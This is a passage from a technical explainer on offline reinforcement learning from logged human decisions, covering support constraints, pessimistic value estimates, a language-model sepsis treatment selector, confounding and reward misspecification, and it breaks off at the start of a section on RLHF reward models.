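With enough data, the neighbourhoods together approximate the full support, without any model of the doctors. The amount of data needed depends on the number of dimensions $d$ of the action. Halving the radius multiplies the required number of cases by about $2^d$, which is four for two doses and about 1,000 for ten. Mao and colleagues also bound how much the critic's estimate can change between a logged action and its neighbour. The patient's response can still change by more than that, so a drug that becomes toxic just above the usual dose could cause harm. The neighbourhood rule doesn't help with a choice between two different drugs, because there are no intermediate actions between them.

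Mao and colleagues compared methods on 15 simulated walking and running tasks and six mazes, where the learner has to join parts of different routes to reach the goal. The table gives average scores per task, calculated from their totals, on a scale where 0 roughly matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. TD3BC, included for comparison, adds an imitation term to a standard algorithm.

| Method | Constraint | Walking and running | Mazes |
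|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC | Density | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| BCQ | Support | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| BEAR | Support | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| SPOT | Support | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Sample | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 79.6 | 73.6 |

The type of constraint alone is a poor predictor of how well an algorithm performs. The three support methods score from 38.8 to 76.0 on the first set of tasks, and BEAR does much worse than BCQ, the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues found. How well an algorithm enforces its constraint seems to matter at least as much as which constraint it uses. ANQ's lead grew when the researchers mixed random behaviour into the expert data, and also when they discarded part of the maze data. As they relaxed $\lambda$, ANQ's scores rose and then fell, and in some runs the value estimates diverged.

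All of these scores come from running the finished policy in a simulator, so they are much better evidence than an estimate from a log. But none of the data came from people, and a simulated robot's state is fully recorded.

### Limiting the untested share of a policy

Sachdeva and colleagues study single decisions and learners that use importance weights. They measure the gap with the support divergence, which is the probability that a policy takes an action nobody took in that context:

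$$D(\pi\mid b)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a:\,b(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x).$$

The support divergence of "give everyone B" in the hospital log is one third. They prove that a single policy with a large support divergence can mislead the learner, however much data there is. In their example, scores run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6 or more, the learner may choose it. At 0.6, this could happen if the policy's untested actions all score −1 and the rest average −0.25. Weighting counts the untested actions as zero, the best possible score, so the bad policy's estimate rises from −0.7 to −0.1 and ties with the good one.

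Developers can ban every unsupported action, fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, or admit only policies whose support divergence is below a limit. A ban is the simplest remedy, but it excludes good actions even when similar actions have worked in similar contexts. It also requires the system to compute the behaviour policy's probabilities for every new case. If earlier learned policies produced parts of the log, the system has to run all of those too.

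Sachdeva and colleagues favour limiting support divergence, which worked well in their experiments and takes little computation. The expected average importance weight equals one minus the support divergence, so a learner can estimate the divergence from the propensities of the logged actions alone. The method therefore suits a website that records its propensities better than a hospital that has to estimate them.

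The limit is also an average over all cases. With a limit of 0.05, a policy could give B to 15% of the kidney patients. If kidney patients made up only 5% of admissions, the policy could give B to all of them.

### A language model proposes and a critic chooses

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system called R-LLMC. The researchers trained it on data from 4,043 intensive-care patients and tested it on data from another 500. Every four hours, the system selects one of the standard 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

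A language model with about four billion parameters reads the patient's measurements as labelled text. Pei and colleagues trained it to write the two dose levels that the clinicians chose, and let it produce nothing else at that point. This gives an exact probability for each of the 25 treatments. A separate critic, trained by the expectile method with $\tau=0.8$, estimates the long-run value of each treatment from numerical data. At each decision, R-LLMC then takes these steps:

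1. Draw eight treatments from the language model's distribution, allowing repeats.
2. Discard those on which the critic's two value estimates differ too much. The cutoff is the level that 75% of logged decisions in a validation set fall below.
3. If none of the eight passes, keep them all.
4. Recommend the remaining treatment with the highest value, using the lower of the two estimates.

Another language model explains the choice after it is made, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. Except for the filter and how the critic learns, this method is close to BCQ with a language model generating the actions and no step that shifts them.

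The selection rule also has an exact formula. Rank the treatments from worst to best, with those that fail the filter at the bottom. Let $F(a)$ be the language model's total probability for treatment $a$ and everything below it, and $F^-(a)$ the total for everything below it alone. Treatment $a$ wins if all eight draws fall at or below it but not all fall strictly below it:

$$\pi(a)=F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8.$$

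If the language model reproduced the doctors' frequencies in the four-drug log and the critic ranked E first, the policy would choose C 27% of the time, D 65% and E 8%. If the filter removed E, the policy would choose C 30% of the time and D 70%. It would never choose F in either case.

On the test patients, R-LLMC had an estimated value of 0.881 against 0.667 for the clinicians, a gain of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Survival scores 1 and death scores −1, discounted by 1% per step. The average stay lasted about ten steps, so a policy with no deaths would score roughly 0.92. An estimate of 0.881 therefore implies that about 2% of patients would die, compared with the 15% who actually did, and it is hard to believe that any change in fluids and vasopressors could reduce mortality that much.

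Pei and colleagues used two evaluators. The 0.214 comes from a doubly robust estimator. The other, fitted Q evaluation, trains a new critic for each policy and reads off its prediction without any weighting. It gave a smaller gain, 0.685 against 0.567. For some policies, the two didn't even agree on the sign:

| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q evaluation | Effective sample size, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
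| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| A critic trained on the clinicians' own decisions | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

The −1.498 is impossible, since the worst possible score is −1. The doubly robust estimator gave −0.108 to the language model on its own, which is meant only to imitate clinicians. That score would mean more than half the patients died, compared with 15% under the clinicians themselves.

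Much of this instability comes from an effective sample size of 1.9. By the end of the stays, one patient had two thirds of R-LLMC's total weight. Fitted Q evaluation contributes 0.118 of the 0.214 gain, and the remaining 0.096 comes from weighted corrections that depend heavily on a few patients. The confidence interval also treats all the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out any error in them.

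An unconstrained policy, in which the critic picks the best of all 25 treatments, had almost the same fitted Q estimate as R-LLMC, at 0.684. But 91.8% of its stepwise importance ratios hit the evaluators' limits of 20 and 1/20, against 47% for R-LLMC and 48% for a version with a small numerical model in place of the language model. Sampling from an imitator kept the policy closer to what clinicians did, which made it somewhat easier to evaluate but barely changed its estimated value.

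A low rate of clipping isn't proof of good overlap. Random treatment hit the clipping limits in only 0.84% of steps and still had an effective sample size of 1. The numerical version gained as much from the selection step as the language model did, and Pei and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the selection, not the use of language.

### How far eight draws can move a policy

Best-of-$N$ selection has a built-in limit on how far it can depart from the model that makes the proposals. Give each possible action a rank $v$ between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best, measured by the share of proposals that fall below it. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of $N$ draws falls below $v$ only if all of them do, which has probability $v^N$, so its density is $Nv^{N-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

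$$\int_0^1 Nv^{N-1}\log\big(Nv^{N-1}\big)\,dv=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a general upper bound on the departure, which for eight draws is about 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With 25 treatments, several draws are often identical, so the actual departure is smaller. In the four-drug example, it is 0.85 nats.

The bound holds however bad the critic is, and developers can tighten it by drawing fewer samples. A second, simpler limit is that no treatment can become more than eight times as likely as the language model made it. But both limits restrict how far the policy can move from the language model, not from the log. Suppose the language model gives a 6% probability to a treatment that no doctor gave to such patients, as the logistic regression did in the example from Zivich and colleagues. If the critic ranks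 that treatment first, the policy will choose it with probability $1-0.94^8$, or 39%. The policy is still within the bound, but the log has no evidence for more than a third of its recommendations for these patients.

### Setting the threshold

A propensity threshold has to protect against both missing data and chance results, and the risk of chance results depends on the number of cases. In the four-drug log, the standard error of the recovery rate is about 4 percentage points for D and 16 for E. A 5% threshold requires at least 50 cases in that log, but only five in a log of 100 patients. With 100,000 patients, even a drug with a propensity of 1% would have 1,000 cases. It therefore makes sense to require a minimum number of similar cases as well as a minimum propensity.

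Developers with a simulator can try several thresholds and keep the one that works best. With only a log, they would have to compare estimated values, which are least reliable for the loosest constraints. In the sepsis study, the doubly robust estimate was 0.931 for R-LLMC, the policy that always followed the critic, and 1.136, an impossible score, for a policy that followed it more loosely across all 25 treatments. A developer choosing the higher estimate would have rejected R-LLMC.

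Pei and colleagues avoided this when they adapted R-LLMC to 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, with five vasopressor levels as the only actions. They blended each policy with a model of the local doctors' decisions and chose the largest share of the new policy that still left enough overlap. At every step, the effective sample size had to be at least 10% of the validation patients, and no patient could account for more than 10% of the weight. The choice didn't depend on estimated values, so it couldn't favour a policy that scored well by luck.

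With this stricter limit, the estimated gain over the doctors fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The patients and actions also differed, so the constraint may not explain the whole drop. The interval includes zero, so this better-supported comparison does not show a clear difference between the new policy and ordinary care.

### When the model of the doctors is wrong

Most support constraints work only as well as the model that estimates the propensities. A strict threshold can tolerate small errors in those estimates. BCQ's relative threshold of 0.3 would exclude the treatment whose propensity was wrongly estimated at 6%, because 6% is less than 0.3 times the alternative's 94%.

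Errors are larger when the model assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of actions. Suppose half the doctors give 100 ml of fluid and half give 900 ml, depending on how they read the case. A model that fits a single bell curve would peak at 500 ml, which nobody gave, and BCQ would then treat that dose as the most typical choice. More flexible generative models can represent both doses, but Mao and colleagues point out that these models are hard to fit, especially with little data.

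Sample constraints avoid this error while the critic is learning, but it can return in the final step. ANQ's policy outputs a single action and learns by minimising the squared distance to the good ones. If 100 ml and 900 ml look equally good, that distance is smallest at 500 ml, so the policy can recommend 500 ml to patients even if no one in the logs received it.

When the log is small, developers can use a behaviour model trained on other data. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) used a pre-trained language model in BCQ, arguing that it gives more robust estimates than a model fitted only to a small set of conversations. However, an action can be common in the pre-training data but absent from the log. The filter will then allow it even though the log contains no outcomes for it.

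### Treatments nobody tried

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if people never took the best action in some state, BCQ can't discover it, no matter how much data it has. The same is true of any strict support or sample constraint. In the four-drug example, the policy would avoid F whether the drug cured 30% of patients or all of them.

This loss is smaller than it seems, because a learner that chose F would rely on the outcome model's assumed form. Where that form can be trusted, as it may be for a dose between two common ones, a neighbourhood constraint recovers part of the benefit.

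Constraints on single actions still allow new sequences of actions. A policy might follow one group of doctors on Monday and another on Tuesday, giving a course of treatment that no patient in the log received. Implicit Q-learning solves the mazes in this way, by joining parts of different logged paths. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods that improve on the logged policy only once, without repeated Bellman updates, did very poorly on the mazes.

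In a maze, the robot's position and motion contain everything that matters for the next move, however it got there, but a patient's record may leave out history that affects the next treatment. Suppose Monday's drug stays in the body and makes Tuesday's drug dangerous, but the state lists only Tuesday's blood pressure and lab results. The data can then contain many examples of each step but none of the two together.

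## Pessimistic value estimates

The constraints in the previous section limit which actions a policy may take, but the learner still ranks the permitted actions by their estimated values, without adjusting for uncertainty. A pessimistic learner keeps every action available and lowers each action's estimated value according to how uncertain the estimate is. It can still choose an action that is rare in the logs, but only if the recorded outcomes are good enough to offset the larger reduction.

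### Choosing by a lower bound

For a single decision, the learner takes the action

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\big(\hat q(a)-u(a)\big),$$

where $u(a)$ is large enough that the true value is unlikely to lie below $\hat q(a)-u(a)$. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a term. The average of $n$ independent cases exceeds the true average by more than $u$ with probability at most $e^{-2nu^2}$. To keep the total chance of error for 21 actions at 5%, each action gets an equal share of it, which gives

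$$u(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(21/0.05)}{2n_a}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{3.02}{n_a}}.$$

In the earlier log of 1,000 similar cases, action A has 800 cases and a recovery rate of 60%, so its lower bound is about 0.54. A rare action with 8 recoveries in 10 cases has a lower bound of 0.25. Even 10 recoveries in 10 cases would give only 0.45, so the learner chooses A. A rare action with a perfect record would need at least 15 cases for the learner to choose it instead.

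This caution can make the learner reject a better action. If one of the rare actions really cured 90% of patients and its record showed 9 cures in 10 cases, its lower bound would be 0.35. The learner would stay with A, and the recovery rate would be 30 percentage points lower than with the better action. At the same recorded rate, the better action would need 24 cases for its lower bound to exceed A's.

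An action with no cases gets the lowest possible bound, 0, so a learner that counts cases this way keeps the kidney patients on drug A, whatever the additive model predicts for B.

### Why only the best policy needs coverage

The guarantee for one decision takes a single line. Let $a^*$ be the best action. Suppose that all the lower bounds hold and that the estimate for $a^*$ is at most $u(a^*)$ too low. Then

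$$q(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat q(\hat a)-u(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat q(a^*)-u(a^*)\;\ge\;q(a^*)-2u(a^*).$$

The first step uses the lower bound for the chosen action. The second holds because the learner chose the action with the highest lower bound, and the third because the estimate for $a^*$ is at most $u(a^*)$ below its true value. The limit doesn't depend on the uncertainty of the chosen action. In the 1,000-case log, the learner loses at most $2u(A)$, or 12 points. For a learner that takes the highest estimate, the same reasoning gives a limit of $u(a^*)+u(\hat a)$, which is 61 points if it picks a rare action.

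Jiang and Xie note that the proof holds for any action $a^*$, not only the best one. So even if the log barely covers the best action, the learner will still do nearly as well as the best of the actions it covers well.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the guarantee to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, as the critic did in the three-day example, but it subtracts an uncertainty term $\Gamma_t(s,a)$ from every value before it takes the maximum. If that term covers the error of every estimate, the learned policy's shortfall is at most

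$$2\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\,\Gamma_t(s_t,a_t),$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would visit.

In the three-day example there are 21 actions on each day, so 63 bounds have to hold at once. That makes the Hoeffding term 0.07 for A and 0.60 for a rare action:

| Day | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for the luckiest rare action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
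| 2 | (0.90 − 0.07) × 0.53 = 0.44 | (1.00 − 0.60) × 0.53 = 0.21 |
| 1 | (0.90 − 0.07) × 0.44 = 0.37 | (1.00 − 0.60) × 0.44 = 0.18 |

The pessimistic learner uses A every day, and 49% of patients recover. With the ordinary critic, the estimated recovery rate was 80% and the actual rate was 32%. The theorem's bound is loose here, since it allows a shortfall of up to 23 points and the actual shortfall is zero.

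The sum follows only the best policy's path, so it doesn't matter how noisy the estimates are for rare actions off that path. The log therefore needs to cover only the best policy, a requirement called single-policy coverage. Without pessimism, the usual guarantees need all-policy coverage, meaning that the log covers every policy the learner might consider. Jiang and Xie give an example in which no log could do that. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, choosing between two drugs each day for 20 days produces about a million paths, and in any log at least one of them will appear no more than about a millionth as often as it would under a policy that follows it.

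The uncertainty about the best policy remains. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that no algorithm can remove it when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They also prove that, in this setting, their algorithm matches the best possible result up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

### Scoring whole policies

Counting cases works only if many patients share a context. Where hardly any do, the learner can put a lower bound on the value of a whole policy instead. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, choose the policy that maximises the doubly robust estimate minus a penalty:

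$$\hat V_{\text{dr}}(\pi)-\beta\,U(\pi),\qquad U(\pi)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{b(\pi(x_i)\mid x_i)}}.$$

The full penalty uses the largest of this quantity and two similar ones, and $\beta$ grows with the complexity of the policy class. If a policy would give any logged patient an action with a propensity of zero, its estimated value is minus infinity. This rules out "give everyone B" in the hospital log.

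For the 300 patients in three groups with propensities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the penalties are:

| Policy | True gain over A for everyone, in points | $U(\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0 | 0.07 |
| B except in the 0.01 group | +4.7 | 0.12 |
| B for everyone | −2.0 | 0.35 |

In the earlier $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$ guarantees, $\eta$ is the smallest propensity of any action in any context. Jin, Ren and colleagues replace it with the smallest propensity among the best policy's own actions. Here that raises the value from 0.01 to 0.1, which makes the bound about three times smaller. They also prove that no method can improve on their guarantee by more than logarithmic factors.

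The theory's constants are too large for a log of this size. Under the theory, 95% confidence requires a $\beta$ of about 50, even with the simplest possible policy class. The penalty on "A for everyone" would then be more than 3, although recovery rates can't exceed 1. In practice, the researchers choose $\beta$ by cross-validation, which compares estimated values on held-out cases. These estimates are least reliable when overlap is weak.

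The method also requires the true propensities, which human logs lack. Jin, Ren and colleagues expect it to be hard to extend the method to estimated propensities, because actions with tiny propensities rarely appear in the log and standard analyses of estimation error assume good overlap. In the Zivich example, the logistic regression estimated a 6% chance for an option that nobody in the group had taken, so the penalty term $1/b$ would be about 17 when it should be infinite.

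### Which worst case to guard against

Jiang and Xie point out that ranking policies by something other than their worst plausible outcome leads to different policies. Suppose the log shows that drug A cures between 50% and 55% of patients and drug B between 45% and 95%. Drug A has the better worst case, but its cure rate could be as much as 45 percentage points below B's, while B's could be at most 10 points below A's. A learner that minimises the largest possible regret would therefore pick B.

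Jiang and Xie also describe a learner that scores each policy by its worst-case gain over a fixed reference policy. If the reference is the doctors' own policy, copying the doctors always has a gain of zero, so the learned policy can't do worse than the doctors as long as the true model is in the learner's set of plausible models. This suits a hospital whose current decisions are tolerable and that mainly wants to avoid making them worse.

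### Conservative Q-learning

Neural networks don't come with reliable error bounds, so practical algorithms often build the pessimism into the critic's training. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, is a widely used 2020 algorithm by several of BEAR's developers. In its common form, the critic minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a b(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2,$$

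where the averages run over the log and the target is the usual Bellman target. The first term inside the brackets is a smooth version of the maximum, so it pushes down whichever actions currently have the highest values. The second pushes up the values of logged actions. Setting the derivative to zero, with a separate value for each state and action, gives

$$Q(s,a)=\text{average target}-\alpha\left(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-1\right),\qquad p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

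CQL therefore lowers an action's value if the action's share $p$ under the critic exceeds its share $b$ in the log, and raises it if $p$ is less than $b$. If nobody took the action, no term balances the downward push, and the value keeps falling as long as training continues.

The four-drug log from the previous section shows the effect of $\alpha$. Doctors gave C to 850 patients, D to 140, E to 10 and F to none, and D is truly the best:

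| $\alpha$ | C | D | E | F | Drug chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 (model's guess) | F |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.49 | keeps falling | D |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | −0.58 | keeps falling | D |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.29 | −2.23 | keeps falling | C |

A small penalty coefficient is enough to rule out both the untested drug and the one that looked good by chance, but a large coefficient makes the learner copy the doctors' usual mistake.

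Hoeffding bounds at 5% total error would also select D, with a lower bound of 0.57. But they depend on the number of cases, while CQL's penalty depends on shares. Suppose the log were 100 times as large and E still had a recorded recovery rate of 80%, now from 1,000 patients. The Hoeffding bound for E would rise to 0.75, and the method would correctly select E. CQL with $\alpha=0.01$ would still value E at 0.49, so a developer with a larger log has to remember to lower $\alpha$.

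Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of the coefficient on a task in which a simulated robot arm moves two cubes. For each setting they recorded the success rate and the share of the policy's actions that fell outside the region containing 95% of an imitator's actions. As $\alpha$ rose from low values, success improved and unsupported actions became rarer. Unsupported actions were rarest at $\alpha=2$, but success peaked at $\alpha=10$. Beyond that, success fell and support didn't improve. (Values on this task can run to −100, so the coefficients aren't comparable with those in the table.)

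Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers all values and brings them so close together that they no longer separate good actions from bad ones. The evidence comes from one task, and they measured support in a two-dimensional projection, against an imitator instead of the log. Still, the result is a problem for a developer without a simulator, who can measure support but not success. In this task, choosing the penalty coefficient that gave the fewest unsupported actions would have been a mistake.

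They argue for removing pessimism from training entirely. In their alternative, an imitator proposes several actions and a separately trained critic picks one, much as in R-LLMC. Over 30 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of implicit Q-learning from 48% to 68%. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because they chose the number of proposals for each task after seeing the success rates. On the cube task, the success rate was 77% with four proposals and 62% with 32, so the critic's errors still hurt performance when it had more actions to choose from.

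### Penalties from several critics

Another approach trains several critics on the same log, starting from different random values, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the two critics that most algorithms already have:

$$Q_{\text{low}}=\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}-\beta\,\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}.$$

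If the critics value a treatment at 0.7 and 0.5, the pessimistic estimate is 0.5 with $\beta=1$ and 0.4 with $\beta=2$. Zhang and colleagues use $\beta=1$ throughout, and at that setting the formula always returns the smaller value. R-LLMC applies the same penalty when it ranks treatments by the lower estimate.

To compute the Bellman target, Zhang and colleagues shift the next action slightly in the direction that raises this lower value, $Q_{\text{low}}$, then value the shifted action with the ordinary critic rather than with $Q_{\text{low}}$. The maximum shift shrinks to zero during training. They report that the method improved two existing algorithms on standard simulated tasks.

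The difference between two critics' estimates is a very noisy measure of uncertainty. Suppose their errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For about 11% of actions, the two estimates will differ by less than 0.02, and the penalty will almost vanish even though both may be far from the true value. A learner that searches many actions can then find one that both critics overestimate.

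Adding critics makes the measure steadier, but it also makes the minimum of their estimates more pessimistic. With independent normal errors, the minimum lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two critics and 1.54 below it for ten. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the mean instead keeps the penalty roughly constant, so developers can add critics without retuning it.

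Jiang and Xie describe a method that takes a chosen class of critics and keeps those that satisfy the Bellman equation on the log about as well as the best one does. It then values a policy by the lowest estimate any of these critics gives, which avoids measuring uncertainty for each action. The PSPI algorithm does this with provable guarantees. ATAC, a practical version for neural networks, trains its critics by the usual repeated updates, and PSPI's proof no longer applies.

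### Uncertainty estimates that miss the gap

All these guarantees require the uncertainty term to be large wherever the estimate is badly wrong. A term that comes from the same model as the estimate may not be. For linear models, Jin, Yang and Wang use a multiple of what is essentially the regression's standard error. In the hospital log, the additive model predicts a recovery rate of 0.5 for kidney patients on B and 0.4 on A. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard errors are:

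| Prediction | Patients with that treatment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure on B | 0 | 10 points |
| Mild infection on B | 20 | 9 points |
| Kidney failure on A | 100 | 5 points |

The model's uncertainty is only slightly greater for a treatment that no kidney patient received than for one with 20 cases. With a penalty of one standard error, B scores 0.40 for kidney patients and A scores 0.35, so the pessimistic learner gives them B. With a penalty of two standard errors, A scores higher by less than half a point. In a log ten times as large, the standard errors would shrink by a factor of about three and B would score higher again, even though the log would still contain no kidney patients on B.

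The theorem is correct, and these standard errors are valid if B adds the same amount in every group, but that assumption is in doubt. An ensemble of additive models would have the same weakness. Each member would estimate B's effect from the other patients and apply it to those with kidney failure, so their estimates would be similar.

With neural networks, the developer doesn't know what form the extrapolation takes. Jiang and Xie describe a common workaround, which treats the network's last layer as a set of known features and applies the linear formula, but this gives up the guarantee. They add that pessimistic algorithms can directly use any better method for measuring uncertainty in ordinary regression. Such a method will help where records are sparse. Where the log has no outcomes, developers have no logged data to check whether the method's uncertainty estimates are large enough,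 so it makes sense to combine a penalty based on those estimates with a count of similar cases.

### When pessimism turns into imitation

Critics of pessimism also object that a cautious enough learner just copies people. CQL copied the doctors in the four-drug example at $\alpha=1$. Hoeffding bounds can have the same effect if the log is small. With the same shares and recovery rates but fewer than about 60 patients, the bound for C, the doctors' usual drug, would be higher than the bound for D, so the learner would choose C.

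With a small log, imitating the doctors is sensible. About eight patients on D are weak evidence for changing everyone's treatment, and the doctors' habits may reflect experience that isn't in the log. Imitation is harder to defend if it continues after the evidence has accumulated. With a fixed coefficient, CQL's penalty doesn't shrink as records accumulate, unlike a penalty based on the number of cases.

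### Confounded records can look certain

An error bound based on the number of cases covers only chance. Suppose 10,000 patients look alike in the log, but half are fit and half are frail, and only the doctors can see which. Drug A cures 80% of the fit patients and 40% of the frail ones. Drug B does ten points worse in both groups. Doctors give B to 90% of the fit patients and 10% of the frail ones:

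| Drug | Patients | Recorded recovery | True recovery if everyone got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 44% | 60% |
| B | 5,000 | 66% | 50% |

The lower bound for B is about 0.64, far above any plausible value for A. A pessimistic learner would therefore choose the worse drug, and more records would only move the bound closer to the wrong value. Jin, Yang and Wang rule this out by assuming that the outcome and the next state depend only on the recorded state and action, though they allow the people in the log to choose actions in any way.

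A developer can widen the bounds to allow for hidden confounding, as Gutman and colleagues did when they decided which patients to defer. In this example, subtracting the same allowance from both drugs would leave B ahead, so the allowance matters only if the learner can also leave the choice to the doctors. The value of current care is 55%, and estimating it doesn't require the no-confounding assumption. An allowance of more than about ten points would therefore make the learner defer. Nobody can tell from the log whether ten points is too much or too little, so someone who knows how the doctors decide has to set the allowance.

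### Good policies from wrong rewards

If pessimistic learners succeed by finding the actions with the best outcomes, they should fail when the recorded outcomes are wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including ATAC, PSPI, CQL and implicit Q-learning. The researchers kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards.

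In tests with a simulated hopping robot, ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than both the policy that had produced the data and a policy trained to imitate that data. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

Li and colleagues trace this to a combination of the algorithm and the data. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to anything outside the log and to states that lead there later. It therefore approximately maximises the given reward under a constraint the developer did not set, which is never to leave the log's support. In the hopping data, a record stops when the robot falls, so a policy stays within the data for a long time by continuing to hop. Even with a meaningless reward, the learner is then choosing among policies that are already fairly good.

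The same thing would happen in the three-day treatment example if its log ended whenever a patient became unstable and every reward were zero. A learner that treated the end of a record as the worst outcome would still choose A on the first two days, because the lower bound on the share of patients who stay in the log is highest for A. An imitator would use A only as often as the doctors did.

The effect disappeared when the data lacked this pattern. In a running task where every record had the same length, agents trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the policy in the data or an agent trained to imitate it. They also did worse than agents trained on the true rewards when the data mixed many different policies, because there were many ways to stay within the log, some good and some bad. A more varied log usually helps, but it also makes the learned policy depend more on the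 reward, so errors in the reward do more harm.

When trained without the true reward, ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat imitation in 15 robot-arm tasks. In these tasks, failed attempts ended at a time limit, while the data marked successful ones as able to continue forever. CQL was robust to wrong rewards in a few of the tasks, and implicit Q-learning got gradually worse as the rewards moved further from the true ones. The decision transformer performed almost the same with every reward, possibly because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns.

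These findings change how to read benchmark scores, including those for similar walking and running tasks in the previous section. A high score may come partly from the way the data were collected and not from learning which actions earn more reward. Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well, and they use the results to measure how much a dataset helps:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\big)}.$$

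Here $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three agents earns 80, the measure is 5. If the worst agent earns 0, the measure is 1.

The same tendency can make a learner safer. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The agents mostly avoided unsafe behaviour and performed about as well as the best specialised methods, except on a group of tasks that were also hard for those methods.

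Human records don't necessarily favour good behaviour in this way. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right policy if staying within the data conflicts with what the user wants. An intensive-care record ends whether the patient dies or recovers and goes home, so a learner that treated both endings as gaps in the data could learn to prolong treatment. The sepsis studies reduce this risk by explicitly scoring survival and death at the end of each stay, so their policies depend more on those scores than the hopping robot's policy did on its rewards.

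## Assistants whose actions are text

The constraints and penalties described so far depend on knowing how often people chose each of a limited set of actions. An assistant that answers patients' questions chooses among more possible replies than any log could hold, and people almost never write exactly the same reply twice, so the developer must decide which logged replies count as evidence about a new one.

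### Overlap when replies don't repeat

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives each token in a 100-token reply a probability of 0.5, the whole reply has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. The probability is never exactly zero, so every reply formally has overlap if a language model produced the log, but the overlap is extremely weak. If a new model makes each of those tokens 10% more likely than the old one did, the importance weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

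A developer can judge overlap by likelihood, the probability of the new reply under a model of whoever wrote the log. Likelihood doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in content. "Take it with food" and "have something to eat when you take it" may have very different likelihoods, although patients would probably do the same thing after reading either.

Sorting replies by type avoids this problem. A log of 1,000 replies may contain 600 that tell the patient to call the clinic, which is enough to count. But, as with doses grouped into long time steps, replies of the same type can differ in ways that affect the outcome.

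### Replies people wrote and replies people compared

Suppose a clinic keeps a log of its nurses' replies to patients and whether each reply solved the problem. Like the hospital's log, it lacks recorded propensities and may be confounded, and the developer can't ask last year's nurses to answer the same questions again.

Most developers of general assistants also use preference data. A model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The behaviour policy is then the model itself, usually called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The developer can compute its probability for any reply and draw new replies from it. Confounding is also less of a concern, because the model's only input was the prompt. These advantages disappear if the developer uses comparisons of replies from another model that is no longer available. The outcome is a rater's opinion of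 a reply, which may differ from the reply's effect on a patient.

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each reply $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,a)$, and that people prefer $a$ to $a'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

People pick the better reply 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. Developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons, then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

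### How optimisation finds overrated replies

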